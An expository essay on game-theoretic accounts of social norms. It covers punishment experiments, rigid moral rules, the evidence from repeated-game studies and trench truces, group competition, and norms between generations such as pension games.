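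Suppose each of the twenty farmers in a village loses 5 points a year by following a rule. If one farmer breaks it, each of the other nineteen will give up half a point to take 1 point from the rule-breaker, and will do the same to anyone who does not join in. A lone rule-breaker saves 5 points and loses 19, while a farmer who stays out of the punishment saves half a point and also loses 19. Neither comparison depends on whether the rule benefits the village, so the same punishment could sustain a useful rule, such as keeping extra cows off the meadow, or a wasteful one, such as burning a tenth of the hay every autumn.

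A harmful norm is therefore hard to remove. In this village, a person gains by breaking the rule only after fifteen others have stopped punishing, so objectors have to act together. A custom's survival is also poor evidence that it serves a purpose, because punishment can make many outcomes stable, as threats do in the folk theorem.

Galan and Izquierdo's result about temptation may make the problem worse. People always have a reason to break a useless, burdensome rule, so its enforcers keep punishing violations. A harmful rule that people rarely want to break might lose its enforcers without anyone noticing, and then disappear quickly once a few people ignore it.

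### What people do when they can punish

Axelrod's players punish only to avoid being punished. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would punish without that incentive. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. Each received 20 units of money and could put any part of it into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit contributed. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32. If one kept all his money while the other three contributed everything, he earned 44 and they earned 24 each.

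In half of the rounds, players could pay 1 unit after contributing to take 3 from another member of their group. Nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not gain from the offender's later good behaviour. Even so, 84% of the participants punished at least once. About three-quarters of the punishments were by above-average contributors against below-average ones. Contributions rose over the rounds when punishment was possible and fell when it was not.

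Fehr and Gächter attributed this behaviour to anger at free riders. Galan and Izquierdo mention brain research suggesting that people enjoy punishing wrongdoers. If Ann's satisfaction at scolding Ben is worth more than 2 points to her, second-order free riding disappears from the norms game. But an evolutionary theory has to explain why people who enjoy costly punishment did not lose out to people who don't enjoy it.

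*Winners Don't Punish*, published in 2008 by Anna Dreber, David Rand, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak, made it harder to explain how punishment turns a habit into a norm. Pairs of students in Boston played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 3/4 chance of another round. Besides cooperating or defecting, a player could pay 1 unit to make the other lose 4. This option increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned most rarely used it. They usually responded to defection by defecting, much as tit-for-tat does.

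The two experiments are compatible. Paying to punish is wasteful in a pair, where withholding help hurts only the offender and saves the cost of helping, but withholding a contribution in a group hurts everyone. The length of the game also matters. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton found in 2008 that groups that stayed together for 50 rounds earned more with punishment than without it, because contributions stayed high and members rarely had to punish.

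But punishers do not always target offenders. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the group game with students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Participants in some cities, including Athens and Muscat, often punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher had, though this was rare in others, such as Boston and Melbourne. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 6 of 20 units in Athens to 18 in Boston. Participants punished contributors more often where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of acts like tax evasion.

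Some of this punishment was probably revenge by people who had been punished earlier. Axelrod's game excludes revenge, because players can punish only defectors and those who fail to punish defectors. His model therefore assumes that people already agree about who deserves punishment. The results from Athens suggest that without that agreement, the power to punish may do little for cooperation.

### Axelrod's other supports for norms

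Besides metanorms, Axelrod discussed other mechanisms, including internalisation, membership, law and reputation. Each can be understood as a change to the payoffs in the norms game.

A person has internalised a norm when breaking it feels bad even if nobody is watching. This lowers the temptation to defect, perhaps below zero. Of the supports for a norm, internalisation takes the least effort because it requires no witnesses, but it may weaken the others. By Galan and Izquierdo's calculation, cutting the temptation from 3 to 0 would reduce the stable level of boldness from 4/169 to 1/169. At that level, failures to punish would almost never come to light, so a group whose members have all internalised the norm might be badly prepared for a newcomer who hasn't.

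Membership in a group makes punishment harsher and easier to carry out. People who join a guild or an alliance accept its rules, and the other members can expel anyone who breaks them. Expulsion is a serious threat only if membership is valuable and the person cannot easily join another group.

Under a legal system, the community pays police and judges to punish, so Ann no longer has to confront Ben herself. The second-order problem remains because people would like others to pay the taxes that fund this, but a state can punish tax evasion too. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the collapse of informal norms could lead people to set up a central authority. Axelrod thought that laws work best when they support existing norms, since the police can't watch everyone.

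Punishing can benefit the punisher by improving her reputation. If Ann's neighbours trust her more after she scolds Ben, she may later gain more than the 2 points she lost by scolding him. This works only if they think the scolding was justified, and people who use different assessment rules may disagree about that.

### Why rules are often rigid

Disagreement is most likely when an offender has an excuse. Ben may have put a second cow on the meadow because his own field was flooded, and most people would accept that as a good reason. Yet many rules allow no excuses. For example, drivers must stop at a red light even when the road is empty.

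In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) explain such rules as a defence against false excuses. In their model, people first decide whether to contribute to a common project. Contributing usually benefits others more than it burdens the contributor, but during hardship, such as illness, the burden exceeds the benefit. Others see whether someone contributed, but a person who is not facing hardship can pass for someone who is, with probability *ε*. New partners then decide in turn whether to trust that person.

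Lie-Panis and colleagues find two cooperative equilibria. Under a flexible norm, partners trust contributors and people who seem to have faced hardship. Under a rigid norm, they trust only contributors. Who contributes depends on patience, measured as the weight between 0 and 1 that a person gives the next round relative to the present one.

Suppose contributing normally reduces a person's payoff by 0.5 and a partner's trust is worth 2. Under the rigid norm, failing to contribute always loses that trust, so people contribute if their patience is at least 0.5/2 = 0.25. If false excuses succeed 40% of the time under the flexible norm, the average loss from failing to contribute is only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the threshold rises to 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42. People with patience between 0.25 and 0.42 are opportunists, who contribute under the rigid norm and make false excuses under the flexible one.

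Under a rigid norm, some people contribute when they should not. If hardship raises a contributor's loss from 0.5 to 2 and others gain 0.75, each contribution made under hardship creates a net loss of 1.25. In this example, people whose patience is at least 2/3 contribute anyway to protect their reputation. This helps keep the rigid norm stable. Since the most patient people contribute even when they are ill, anyone who does not contribute is probably less patient and riskier to trust, even if his excuse is true.

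Only the flexible norm can last when people are patient and excuses are hard to fake, and only the rigid norm can last when people are less patient and excuses are easier to fake. Either can last under conditions in between, but cooperation fails altogether when people are very impatient. Lie-Panis and colleagues therefore expect rigid rules among strangers and in societies with little trust, and more flexible ones among family and friends. They also expect people to make fewer allowances for fatigue than for a visible injury. They point out that passengers are more likely to give up a seat to a woman in late pregnancy than to one in early pregnancy, although both may need it equally.

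These examples fit the model, but Lie-Panis and colleagues collected no new data, and rigid rules have other possible explanations. A fixed rule is easier to remember, and people can use it to predict when others will join them in punishing an offender. A better test would compare similar communities before and after excuses became easier to check. If the model is right, a village that acquires a trusted doctor should become more willing to excuse the sick from work.

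## Does the evidence show that human norms arose from repeated games?

The models show that repeated dealings, reputation and punishment could sustain norms. Showing that they produced the norms people actually have requires evidence for three separate claims: that people respond to repetition as the models predict, that existing norms have the content the models predict, and that repeated games were the historical cause. The first claim could be true without the third, because people who respond sensibly to repetition today may have got their norms in some other way.

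### Do people respond to repetition?

In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the continuation probability *w* exactly by drawing a random number after each round to decide whether the same pair plays on. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan did this in 1978 with payoffs equivalent to a donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, for which the theoretical threshold is *w* = 1/3. Participants cooperated in 19% of first rounds when *w* was 0.105 and in only 36% when it was 0.895, a weak response to such a large change. But each person played just one repeated game at each value of *w*, against a computer program.

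Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey that appeared in print in 2018, pooled 15 later papers whose 2,415 participants mostly played many repeated games in a row. From these data they estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs:

| Experience | *w* = 0.105 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.895 |
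|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly distinguish between a short future and a long one, but experienced players do.

Many players defect even when *w* is above the threshold. Across all the experiments, 53% of players cooperated at the start of their fifteenth game when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 17% when it could not. Those who defected when it could be an equilibrium may have doubted that their partners would reciprocate. Reciprocators need a minimum share of the population to do better than defectors, and a player who doesn't know his partner's strategy should cooperate only if he thinks the chance of meeting a reciprocator is higher than that minimum.

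Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where cooperating was worthwhile even if few of the other players were reciprocators. In one treatment with *w* = 7/8, a player needed to believe that about 5% of the others were reciprocators for cooperation to be worthwhile, and 86% cooperated at the start of the seventh game. In another treatment with the same *w*, players lost much more when they were betrayed. The share of reciprocators they needed to expect rose to 35%, and only about a third of them cooperated.

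Participants also carried their expectations from one partner to the next. Those whose last partner had begun by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to begin their next game by cooperating, usually with a different partner. This supports the idea that norms help people choose an equilibrium by setting their expectations of each other.

Two other predictions did less well. Backward induction predicts that a known last round will destroy cooperation from the start. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found less cooperation when players knew the last round than when the ending was random, but a later experiment on contributions to a group project found no such difference on average. In games of known length, people reliably stop cooperating near the end. The other prediction was that people would play win-stay, lose-shift, which did well in Nowak and Sigmund's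 simulations, but it never accounted for a sizeable share of what people did. In 15 of 17 treatments, most players used always defect, grim or tit-for-tat.

The first claim is therefore well supported for people who have had time to learn the game. However, all the participants had grown up in societies that already had norms, so their behaviour cannot show where norms came from.

### Do norms have the content the models predict?

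The folk theorem predicts almost nothing about what norms require, but a more specific theory treats each moral rule as the solution to a particular kind of game. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, derived seven rules this way and predicted that no society would consider it bad to follow them. They searched an archive of ethnographies on 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions, and read 3,460 paragraphs. These contained 962 moral judgments about the seven kinds of behaviour, of which 961 were favourable.

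| Behaviour | Source of the prediction | Societies with evidence of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | Conflicts settled by prior possession | 54 |
| Helping family | Kin selection | 47 |
| Helping one's group | Coordination games | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | Contests in which the weaker side yields | 35 |
| Being brave | Contests in which each side displays its strength | 32 |
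| Dividing a disputed resource | Bargaining games | 9 |

The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. An ethnographer reported that they admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. In seven other passages, the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

The figure of 961 out of 962 is weaker evidence than it appears. A paragraph that merely mentioned "property rights" counted as approval of them, and two of the three people who classified the paragraphs also wrote the study. A society that condemned bravery as such would also be surprising, since people rarely call an act brave unless they admire it. The counts of societies are more informative, but they partly reflect how much ethnographers had written. Curry and colleagues found more of the rules in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. They could record only whether a rule was present, so they could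 not test their further prediction that societies rank the rules differently according to the problems they face.

Only one of the seven rules comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the theory is right, it supports Skyrms's view that a society contains many kinds of games and gives repetition a limited role in the origin of norms. The low count for fairness also fits poorly with Binmore's view that people everywhere use fairness to choose among equilibria. But the researchers counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute, and left out the ample praise they found for sharing in general.

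In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people also moralise things that have little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead. He added that rats and dogs cooperate, presumably without any idea of duty. A theory of cooperation therefore has to explain why people see returning a favour as an obligation and not just as pleasant or useful.

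Experiments can measure how strong a norm is, which ethnographies rarely do. Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported in 2005 on 15 small-scale societies in which people played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the proposal is rejected, neither player gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer very little. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

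These differences matched differences in daily life. Machiguenga families do most of their work on their own, whereas a whale hunt needs a large crew and rules for sharing the catch. Offers were higher in societies where people cooperated more outside the family and traded more in markets. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half, apparently because a large gift there creates a debt the recipient may not want.

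The players were anonymous and played once, so they could not expect to be repaid. They seem to have applied rules they learned elsewhere, which supports the idea that norms reflect the games people regularly play. The link between markets and generosity is harder to reconcile with direct reciprocity, since market traders deal with more strangers than people in isolated villages do. If generosity came only from long relationships with a few partners, the villagers should have been more generous.

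### Truces in the trenches

A case in which repeated meetings produced a norm where there had been none would support the third claim. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod thought he had found one in the First World War. He relied on a book by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had collected diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) describes the truces that Ashworth documented. Along some stretches of the front the two sides stopped attacking each other altogether, while along others they held their fire at mealtimes or spared certain areas. They did this even though senior commanders constantly pressed them to fight.

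Axelrod explained the truces as cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The same small units faced each other for weeks, so a unit that shelled the enemy's supply road could expect shells on its own. This would also explain why truces were rare in more mobile wars, where units seldom met the same enemy twice. In his account, truces broke down when headquarters began ordering raids. Soldiers could fake an attack by aiming their rifles too high, but they could not fake a raid, because their commanders expected prisoners or bodies as proof.

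The explanation requires that soldiers had something to gain by shooting. *Methodology as ideology* (Gelman, 2008) argues that they generally did not, and that holding fire reduced their immediate risk. Suppose a soldier gets 3 points when neither side shoots. In a prisoner's dilemma, he would get more by shooting, perhaps 5, and would hold back only because the enemy might retaliate later. If shooting puts him in danger and leaves him with 2, he will hold his fire even if he will never face that enemy again. Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) called Axelrod's story so elegant that few people had questioned it. In a later post on the site Good Authority, Gelman credited the political scientist Joanne Gowa with making the same criticism in a 1986 review.

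Both sides may be partly right. The soldiers Ashworth describes deliberately showed that they could retaliate. Snipers, for example, fired at one spot on a wall until they had made a hole. Such displays would have been pointless if the other side had no reason to attack, though that reason may have been orders rather than the soldiers' own wishes. A soldier whose officer was watching might be punished for not shooting, so his situation could have been close to a prisoner's dilemma. When no officer was watching, Gelman's simpler explanation seems better.

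In *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, Seiyama (2018) considers the truces inconsistent with their usual reading as an equilibrium between two tit-for-tat players. Snipers and artillery did attack occasionally, and the other side retaliated, but the fighting did not escalate. This counts against tit-for-tat in particular, which, unlike more forgiving strategies, cannot end a cycle of retaliation that began by accident.

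Northcott and Alexandrova consider Axelrod's analysis arguably the best detailed application of the prisoner's dilemma to a real event, but they think its success is greatly overstated. Arnold (2015), in *How Models Fail*, likewise finds practically no successful empirical applications of the simulations in more than thirty years.

Even if Axelrod was right about the payoffs, the truces are weak evidence about the origin of norms, because the soldiers had already learned at home to return favours and retaliate for injuries. At most, the truces show that repeated contact can extend this habit to enemies within weeks, but they don't show how people first acquired it.

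### Three other explanations

One rival explanation also relies on repeated interaction, but in the distant past. As Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Super-additive cooperation*, our ancestors lived in small groups and usually met the same people again, so selection favoured those who treated any new acquaintance from their own group as a possible long-term partner. On this account, wrongly expecting to meet someone again did little harm, whereas wrongly expecting not to did a lot.

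Suppose Ben plays the donation game with a reciprocator and does not know whether they will meet only once or have a 0.9 chance of meeting again after each round. If he helps, he earns 2 points in a single meeting or an average of 20 in a long relationship. If he refuses, he earns 3 either way. Helping earns him more on average if the chance of a long relationship is more than one in eighteen. An instinct to help could therefore have been a good rule in a small band and persist in a city, where helpers often lose more than they gain. This would explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, but it does not by itself explain why the Machiguenga and the Lamalera behave so differently.

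A second explanation is that people choose their partners. If Ann fails to help Ben, he can exchange help with somebody else instead of retaliating. Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein developed this idea for animals in the 1990s, and Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber used it in 2013 to explain human fairness. Suppose Ann and Ben can earn 10 points by working together, and Ben offers Ann 3. If others would offer her 5 and she loses 1 point by searching for them, she leaves. Ben has to offer at least 4 to keep her, and the less she loses by searching, the closer his offer has to be to 5. Competition for partners thus produces a fair division without punishment. This works only where people can compare offers and are free to leave, so it explains norms between trading partners better than the obligations of a serf or a child.

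The third explanation is competition between groups with different cultures. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can make almost any rule stable within a group, so neighbouring groups may settle on different rules. Groups whose rules help them feed themselves, fight or attract newcomers then expand, or their neighbours copy them. The usual objection to group selection, that migration soon makes groups alike, is weaker for customs than for genes, because a migrant can adopt the customs of her new village but not its genes. Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated in 2009 that about 8% of the variation in people's values lay between neighbouring countries, compared with less than 1% of genetic variation.

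In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of how often groups in New Guinea died out to estimate that a useful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to replace its alternatives through group extinction. Norms that changed within a lifetime must have spread in another way, such as by copying.

### Repetition and group competition together

Efferson and colleagues compared repetition and group competition in the same model, first separately and then together. They simulated 40 groups of 24 people. In each interaction, one person can give any part of an endowment to another, who can then give something back. The recipient gets double the amount given each time. A strategy consists of a first gift and a rule for responding to the partner's last gift.

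With endowments of 10 points, four such rules might look like this:

| Type of rule | Gives after getting nothing | Gives after a gift of 10 | Two people who both use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reciprocity | 0 | 10 | Stay at the first gift |
| Escalating | 2 | 10 | Rise to 10 |
| De-escalating | 0 | 8 | Fall to 0 |
| Ambiguous | 2 | 8 | Settle at 5 |

Most earlier models left out ambiguous reciprocity, which responds to a small gift with a larger one and to a large gift with a smaller one, and which is very damaging to cooperation. In a population of escalators, everyone gives 10 and earns 20 points per interaction. Because nobody gives less, the amount an escalator would give after getting nothing doesn't affect anyone's payoff, so it can drift. If it drifts from 2 up to 8, the escalators become too forgiving. A newcomer who uses ambiguous reciprocity will settle into giving them 7.7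 points and getting gifts of 9.5, which double to 19.1. The newcomer then earns 21.4 points, which is more than the escalators earn with each other and more than the 17.7 a newcomer would have earned against the original, stricter escalators.

In the simulations with repetition alone, cooperation evolved and lasted only when the rules excluded ambiguous strategies. Otherwise, escalators spread, ambiguous players invaded them, and de-escalators then replaced the ambiguous players. The results barely changed when relationships lasted 1,000 interactions instead of 100, or when gifts were quadrupled instead of doubled. Drift also undermined tit-for-tat and Axelrod's metanorms. Occasional mistakes can protect reciprocity in other models, but they did not rescue it in these simulations.

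Group competition alone did little better. It sustained cooperation within groups only if migration was relatively low, if the richer group nearly always won, and if migrants moved before cooperating. Migrants who moved after cooperating would have taken the gains with them before their group had to compete.

Together, repetition and group competition often produced far more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects, in some cases even when two-thirds of each group migrated every generation. Repetition made a cooperative equilibrium possible, and competition gave groups of escalators an advantage large enough to offset the damage from drift. The groups did not have to differ much, as only about 4–7% of the variation in strategies lay between them. Group competition thus selected an equilibrium, the role that Binmore gives to fairness.

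The combined model also predicts, unusually, that people will start generously and escalate with members of their own group, but start low and de-escalate with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues tested this with 143 adults from the Ngenika and the Perepka, two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea who live about 30 kilometres apart and remember no hostilities with each other. Each pair played once, with endowments worth about half a high daily wage. The second player stated in advance how much to return for each possible gift. As predicted, players escalated with their own group and de-escalated with the other. Models with only repetition or only group competition generally predicted de-escalation with everyone.

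This seriously weakens the claim that repetition alone is enough, because the strategies that destroy cooperation are simple and require a memory of only one move. But players in the model meet partners at random, cannot leave a bad partner for a better one, and respond only to the last gift. They also have no reputation among third parties and cannot give up some of their own payoff to punish others. The result therefore counts against direct reciprocity between pairs as a complete explanation, but leaves open whether repetition combined with partner choice or reputation would be enough. The experiment is also compatible with a purely learned norm, since people who grow up among generous neighbours may expect less from outsiders and give less in return.

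### Which observations would tell the accounts apart

All of these accounts predict that people will be generous to neighbours, so further evidence of such generosity does not help to choose between them. They differ in other situations:

| Account | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | People help less when partners can easily leave | Strong norms of helping among people who seldom meet twice |
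| Partner choice | People help more when partners can easily leave | Equal generosity where nobody can choose a partner |
| Small-band instincts | Similar generosity to one-time partners in all societies | Large differences between societies that experience cannot remove |
| Cultural group competition | Norms spread as the groups that hold them grow or attract imitators | The same norms spread equally well where groups did not compete |
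| Repetition with group competition | Escalation with insiders and de-escalation with outsiders in many societies | The same response to both |

Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that when players expected a game to end very soon, cooperation fell from 49% to 20% as they gained experience. People apparently bring a habit of cooperating into the laboratory and give it up when it does not benefit them. A learned custom would respond to experience this way, but an instinct might too. Henrich's results favour custom, because average offers differ by a factor of two between societies even though all humans descend from people who lived in small bands.

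The clearest test between direct reciprocity and partner choice is whether people help a partner more or less once they can leave. A new road might let Ben exchange help with farmers in three other villages. If he used to help Ann only because he was stuck with her, he should now help her less, since he can cheat her and find someone else. If he helps to be chosen as a partner, he should help her more, as long as the other farmers can learn how he treated her. Researchers could compare villages before and after such roads open.

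Tests of group competition are harder to find. Efferson and colleagues point out that even a good estimate of how often prehistoric groups fought would not show how important that competition was. Researchers would also need to know which groups fought each other, who died, and whether the more cooperative side usually won.

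## How can norms hold between generations that cannot repay each other?

If Ben helps Ann with her hay, she can help him with his roof next month. His mother cannot repay him, because she is too old to work and will die before he is old. Kin selection also does little to explain why he would feed her, because she can have no more children. Yet people support their aged parents, and in many countries they also pay for the pensions of strangers.

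Game theorists explain norms between generations that cannot repay each other by supposing that someone else repays the helper. For example, Ben supports his mother, and his daughter later supports him. This resembles indirect reciprocity, except that help passes only from younger people to older ones.

### The pension game

An overlapping-generations game is a repeated game in which old players leave and young ones enter, so no player stays throughout. In a simple version, each generation lives for two periods, first young and then old, so one young and one old generation are alive at any time. The young can give up 1 point to give the old 3, because a healthy farmer can easily spare food that someone who can no longer farm badly needs.

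Let *p* be the chance that the next generation will support Ben's generation if his generation pays. If those who refuse get nothing in old age, Ben gets 3*p* − 1 on average by paying and 0 by refusing, so paying is worthwhile if *p* is at least 1/3.

| Chance of support in old age | Pays when young | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 0 |

The threshold is again *c*/*b*, but *p* is now the chance that there will be another generation multiplied by the chance that it will keep the rule. If these are 90% and 50%, *p* is 45%, which is still enough. If everybody knew which generation would be the last, its members would refuse to give support. The generation before would expect this and refuse too, and so on back to the present.

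The threshold also assumes that Ben gets no support if he refuses. Suppose his daughter is soft-hearted and would support him 80% of the time even then. Paying could raise his chance of support by at most 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.6 points to him and costs 1, so he does better to refuse. The difference between his chance of support if he pays and his chance if he refuses has to be at least 1/3.

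Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, studied a game in which people have an income when they are young, have none when they are old, and cannot save, as Rangel (2003) describes it in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*. The game has equilibria in which every young generation supports the old one and all of them are better off. People who can save have less to fear from being refused support, so the norm of supporting the old should be harder to maintain where saving is easy.

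The game treats each generation as one player. This assumption fits a family with one child better than a national pension system, where each young person would gain by leaving the payment to others, so a government has to collect it.

### Punishing the right generation

A norm of supporting one's parents depends on the threat to withhold support from those who refused it to their own parents. The obvious rule, to support your parents only if they supported theirs, allows a single refusal to end support permanently. Suppose generation 3 breaks the rule by refusing to support generation 2, and generation 4 punishes it by refusing in turn. Generation 5 sees that generation 4 refused to support its parents, so it refuses too, and so does every later generation.

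If the rule condemns even justified refusals, generation 4 can foresee that it will lose its own support by punishing its guilty parents. If it supports them, it gives up 1 and later receives 3. If it punishes them, it gives up nothing and receives nothing. It therefore does better to overlook the offence, and generation 3, knowing this, can refuse without fear of punishment. Image scoring has the same flaw, because it also condemns people for justified refusals.

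The remedy is again to judge each generation by its standing. A generation is in good standing if it supported parents in good standing or refused parents in bad standing. The young support the old only if the old are in good standing. The table compares the two rules when generation 3 refuses without an excuse and every other generation does what its rule requires.

| Generation | Crude rule: supports its parents? | Lifetime payoff | Standing rule: supports its parents? | Lifetime payoff |
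|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | −1 | Yes | −1 |
| 3 | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| 4 | No | 0 | No | 3 |
| 5 | No | 0 | Yes | 2 |
| 6 | No | 0 | Yes | 2 |

Under the standing rule, generation 3 gets 0 points instead of the 2 it could have had, and support resumes once that generation has died. Rangel's version of the rule, like stern judging, also puts a generation in bad standing if it supports undeserving parents. He proved that this rule can sustain any series of payments that some equilibrium can sustain.

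A punisher in Axelrod's norms game lost 2 points, but here a young generation that punishes by withholding support saves a point, so nobody is tempted to leave the punishing to others. However, Generation 4 ends up with 3 points, more than anyone who kept the rule when no punishment was due, so the young have a motive to find their parents guilty. The rule is safe only if the next generation can tell true accusations from self-serving ones. Generation 2, which did nothing wrong, gets no compensation.

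### Members who come and go

Some groups last longer than any member stays, without anyone having to support the old. Suppose three partners run a workshop. Each stays for three years, and every year one leaves and another joins. A partner who works hard loses 2 points and earns the workshop 3, which the three share equally. He gets back only 1 point, so if he thinks only of this year, he will not work hard.

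A partner in his last year cannot be made to work, because nobody can punish him afterwards. But the other two can work under the threat that everyone will stop if either of them is idle. Together they bring in 6 points, or 2 for each partner. A newcomer therefore breaks even in each of his first two years and earns 2 points in his last. If he is idle in his first year, he gets 1 point from his colleague's work and nothing after that, so he would rather work for two years and be idle only in the third.

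Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that an organisation with no fixed end changes the incentives of members whose careers will end, so they cooperate more than they would in a single round. He also showed that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. In the workshop, too, the two newer partners do the work, and each is rewarded for it only in his last year.

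Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a folk theorem for groups with overlapping generations. Such groups can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if members live long enough and overlap for long enough. The theorem needs no special assumption about the game they play in each period, including Fudenberg and Maskin's condition for singling out an offender, because the group can reward those who punished him after he dies.

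These theorems require long lives because every member has a last period in which the others cannot influence him. The pension game works with lives of only two periods because the old only receive. However, both kinds of game usually assume that newcomers know everything that happened before they arrived.

### What the young know about the past

To apply the standing rule, the young must know whether their parents' refusal was justified. That depends on what their grandparents did, which depends on what their great-grandparents did, and so on. Bhaskar (1998) found in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* that even mild limits on this knowledge can end all support when nobody chooses at random.

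Suppose each generation can see only what the previous two did. Generation 5 can then see what generations 4 and 3 did, but generation 6, which will decide whether to support generation 5 in old age, cannot see what generation 3 did. Generation 6 therefore cannot base its decision on generation 3's conduct, so generation 5 has no reason to take that conduct into account. The same is true of every generation, so each will respond at most to what its own parents did.

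If generation 6 responds only to what generation 5 did, it will treat a given choice by generation 5 the same way whatever generation 4 did. Generation 5 then has no reason to take generation 4's conduct into account. By the same reasoning, no generation responds to earlier conduct, so refusing support has no consequences and nobody gives it. Support would unravel in the same way if memory reached back a hundred generations. It therefore requires unlimited memory, just as cooperation in a repeated game requires that the number of rounds have no upper limit.

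Support can return if people choose at random. Suppose the young always support parents who supported their own parents, and support parents who refused with a probability of 2/3. Giving support takes 1 point and receiving it adds 3, so a person who supports his parents ends with −1 + 3 = 2 points, and one who refuses expects 2/3 × 3 = 2. He therefore gains nothing by breaking the rule, and to follow it he needs to know only whether his parents supported theirs. With the same point values, 2/3 is also the highest probability with which generous tit-for-tat can forgive a refusal.

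This solution depends on an exact tie, which real life would break. A man's fondness for his mother or a bad harvest would settle his choice, regardless of how his parents behaved. Bhaskar found that equilibria of this kind do not survive small random differences in what people want. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, by Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), extends the argument to any game in which players move one at a time and all but perhaps one of them have limited lives and limited knowledge of the past. In these games, the only equilibria that survive such differences are those in which people ignore any past event that no longer affects their payoffs.

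The argument fails when several people decide at once, because two players who respond to the same old event can give each other a reason to keep responding to it. The type of game can also matter. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, found that cooperation fails in certain classes of games when newcomers see only recent history.

Asking the old about the past is not very reliable, because a man who let his father starve has good reason to say that his father deserved it. A trustworthy public record would work better. It could be very short, since the young need to know only whether the current old are in good standing. But that judgment sums up the whole history, and whoever makes it has the same power as the institutions that settle reputations under indirect reciprocity.

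It is hard to say how much of this applies to families. If Ben loves his mother enough, he will feed her whatever his daughter does later, and he needs no threat. Bhaskar's result applies to support that depends on the threat alone. Where people have only short memories and no records, affection probably explains more of the support than the game does.

### Duties to people not yet born

The pension game covers duties to the old, but duties to the distant future are harder to explain because the people who would benefit are not yet alive to give anything back. Rangel begins his article with the essayist Joseph Addison's question about future generations: "What have they done for me?"

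People in Rangel's model live through three ages. The middle-aged decide how much to spend on the old and how much on things that only later generations will enjoy, such as a forest. If the forest is the only decision, selfish people spend nothing on it. They benefit from trees planted before them, but no later planting can benefit them, so nobody can reward or punish them by planting more or less.

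The solution is to connect the two decisions by having the next generation support old people only if they supported their own parents and planted trees. In the earlier example, someone certain of support gains 2 points from the pension arrangement, so he would give up as much as 2 points for the forest to keep his pension. If he thinks the chance of support is only 50%, he gains only half a point and would give up at most that much for trees.

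Rangel points out that, since the pension provides the incentive, whether people will pay for an investment does not depend on its return, its risk or how far off its benefits lie. A forest that will save a distant generation from floods is as easy to sustain as a monument that nobody will ever visit, if the two cost the same. Boyd and Richerson's villagers had the same problem, since they could enforce a useless rule as easily as a useful one.

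Rangel also found that a compulsory pension can crowd out spending on the future. If the law guarantees Ben's pension, the next generation cannot withhold it to punish him for neglecting the forest. A democracy can avoid this problem if most voters gain from the pension system and believe that later voters will keep it only if today's voters invest in the future. But pensioners generally draw the same pension whatever their generation did to the forests, so it is doubtful that many voters believe this. Punishment also requires the next generation to notice the offence while the offenders are alive, and it may not do so if they have buried something poisonous.

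### An experiment with later groups

People may protect the future because they care about it, even when later generations cannot repay them. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues created a game with this structure. Five people formed a generation and shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If together they took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next five people. If they took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another one.

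A selfish player takes 20, since he will be out of the game before the next group plays, but 68% of the participants took no more than their fair share of 10. Even so, only 4 of the 18 games that continued to a second generation still had a pool, and none did by the fourth. In most groups, a minority had used up the pool.

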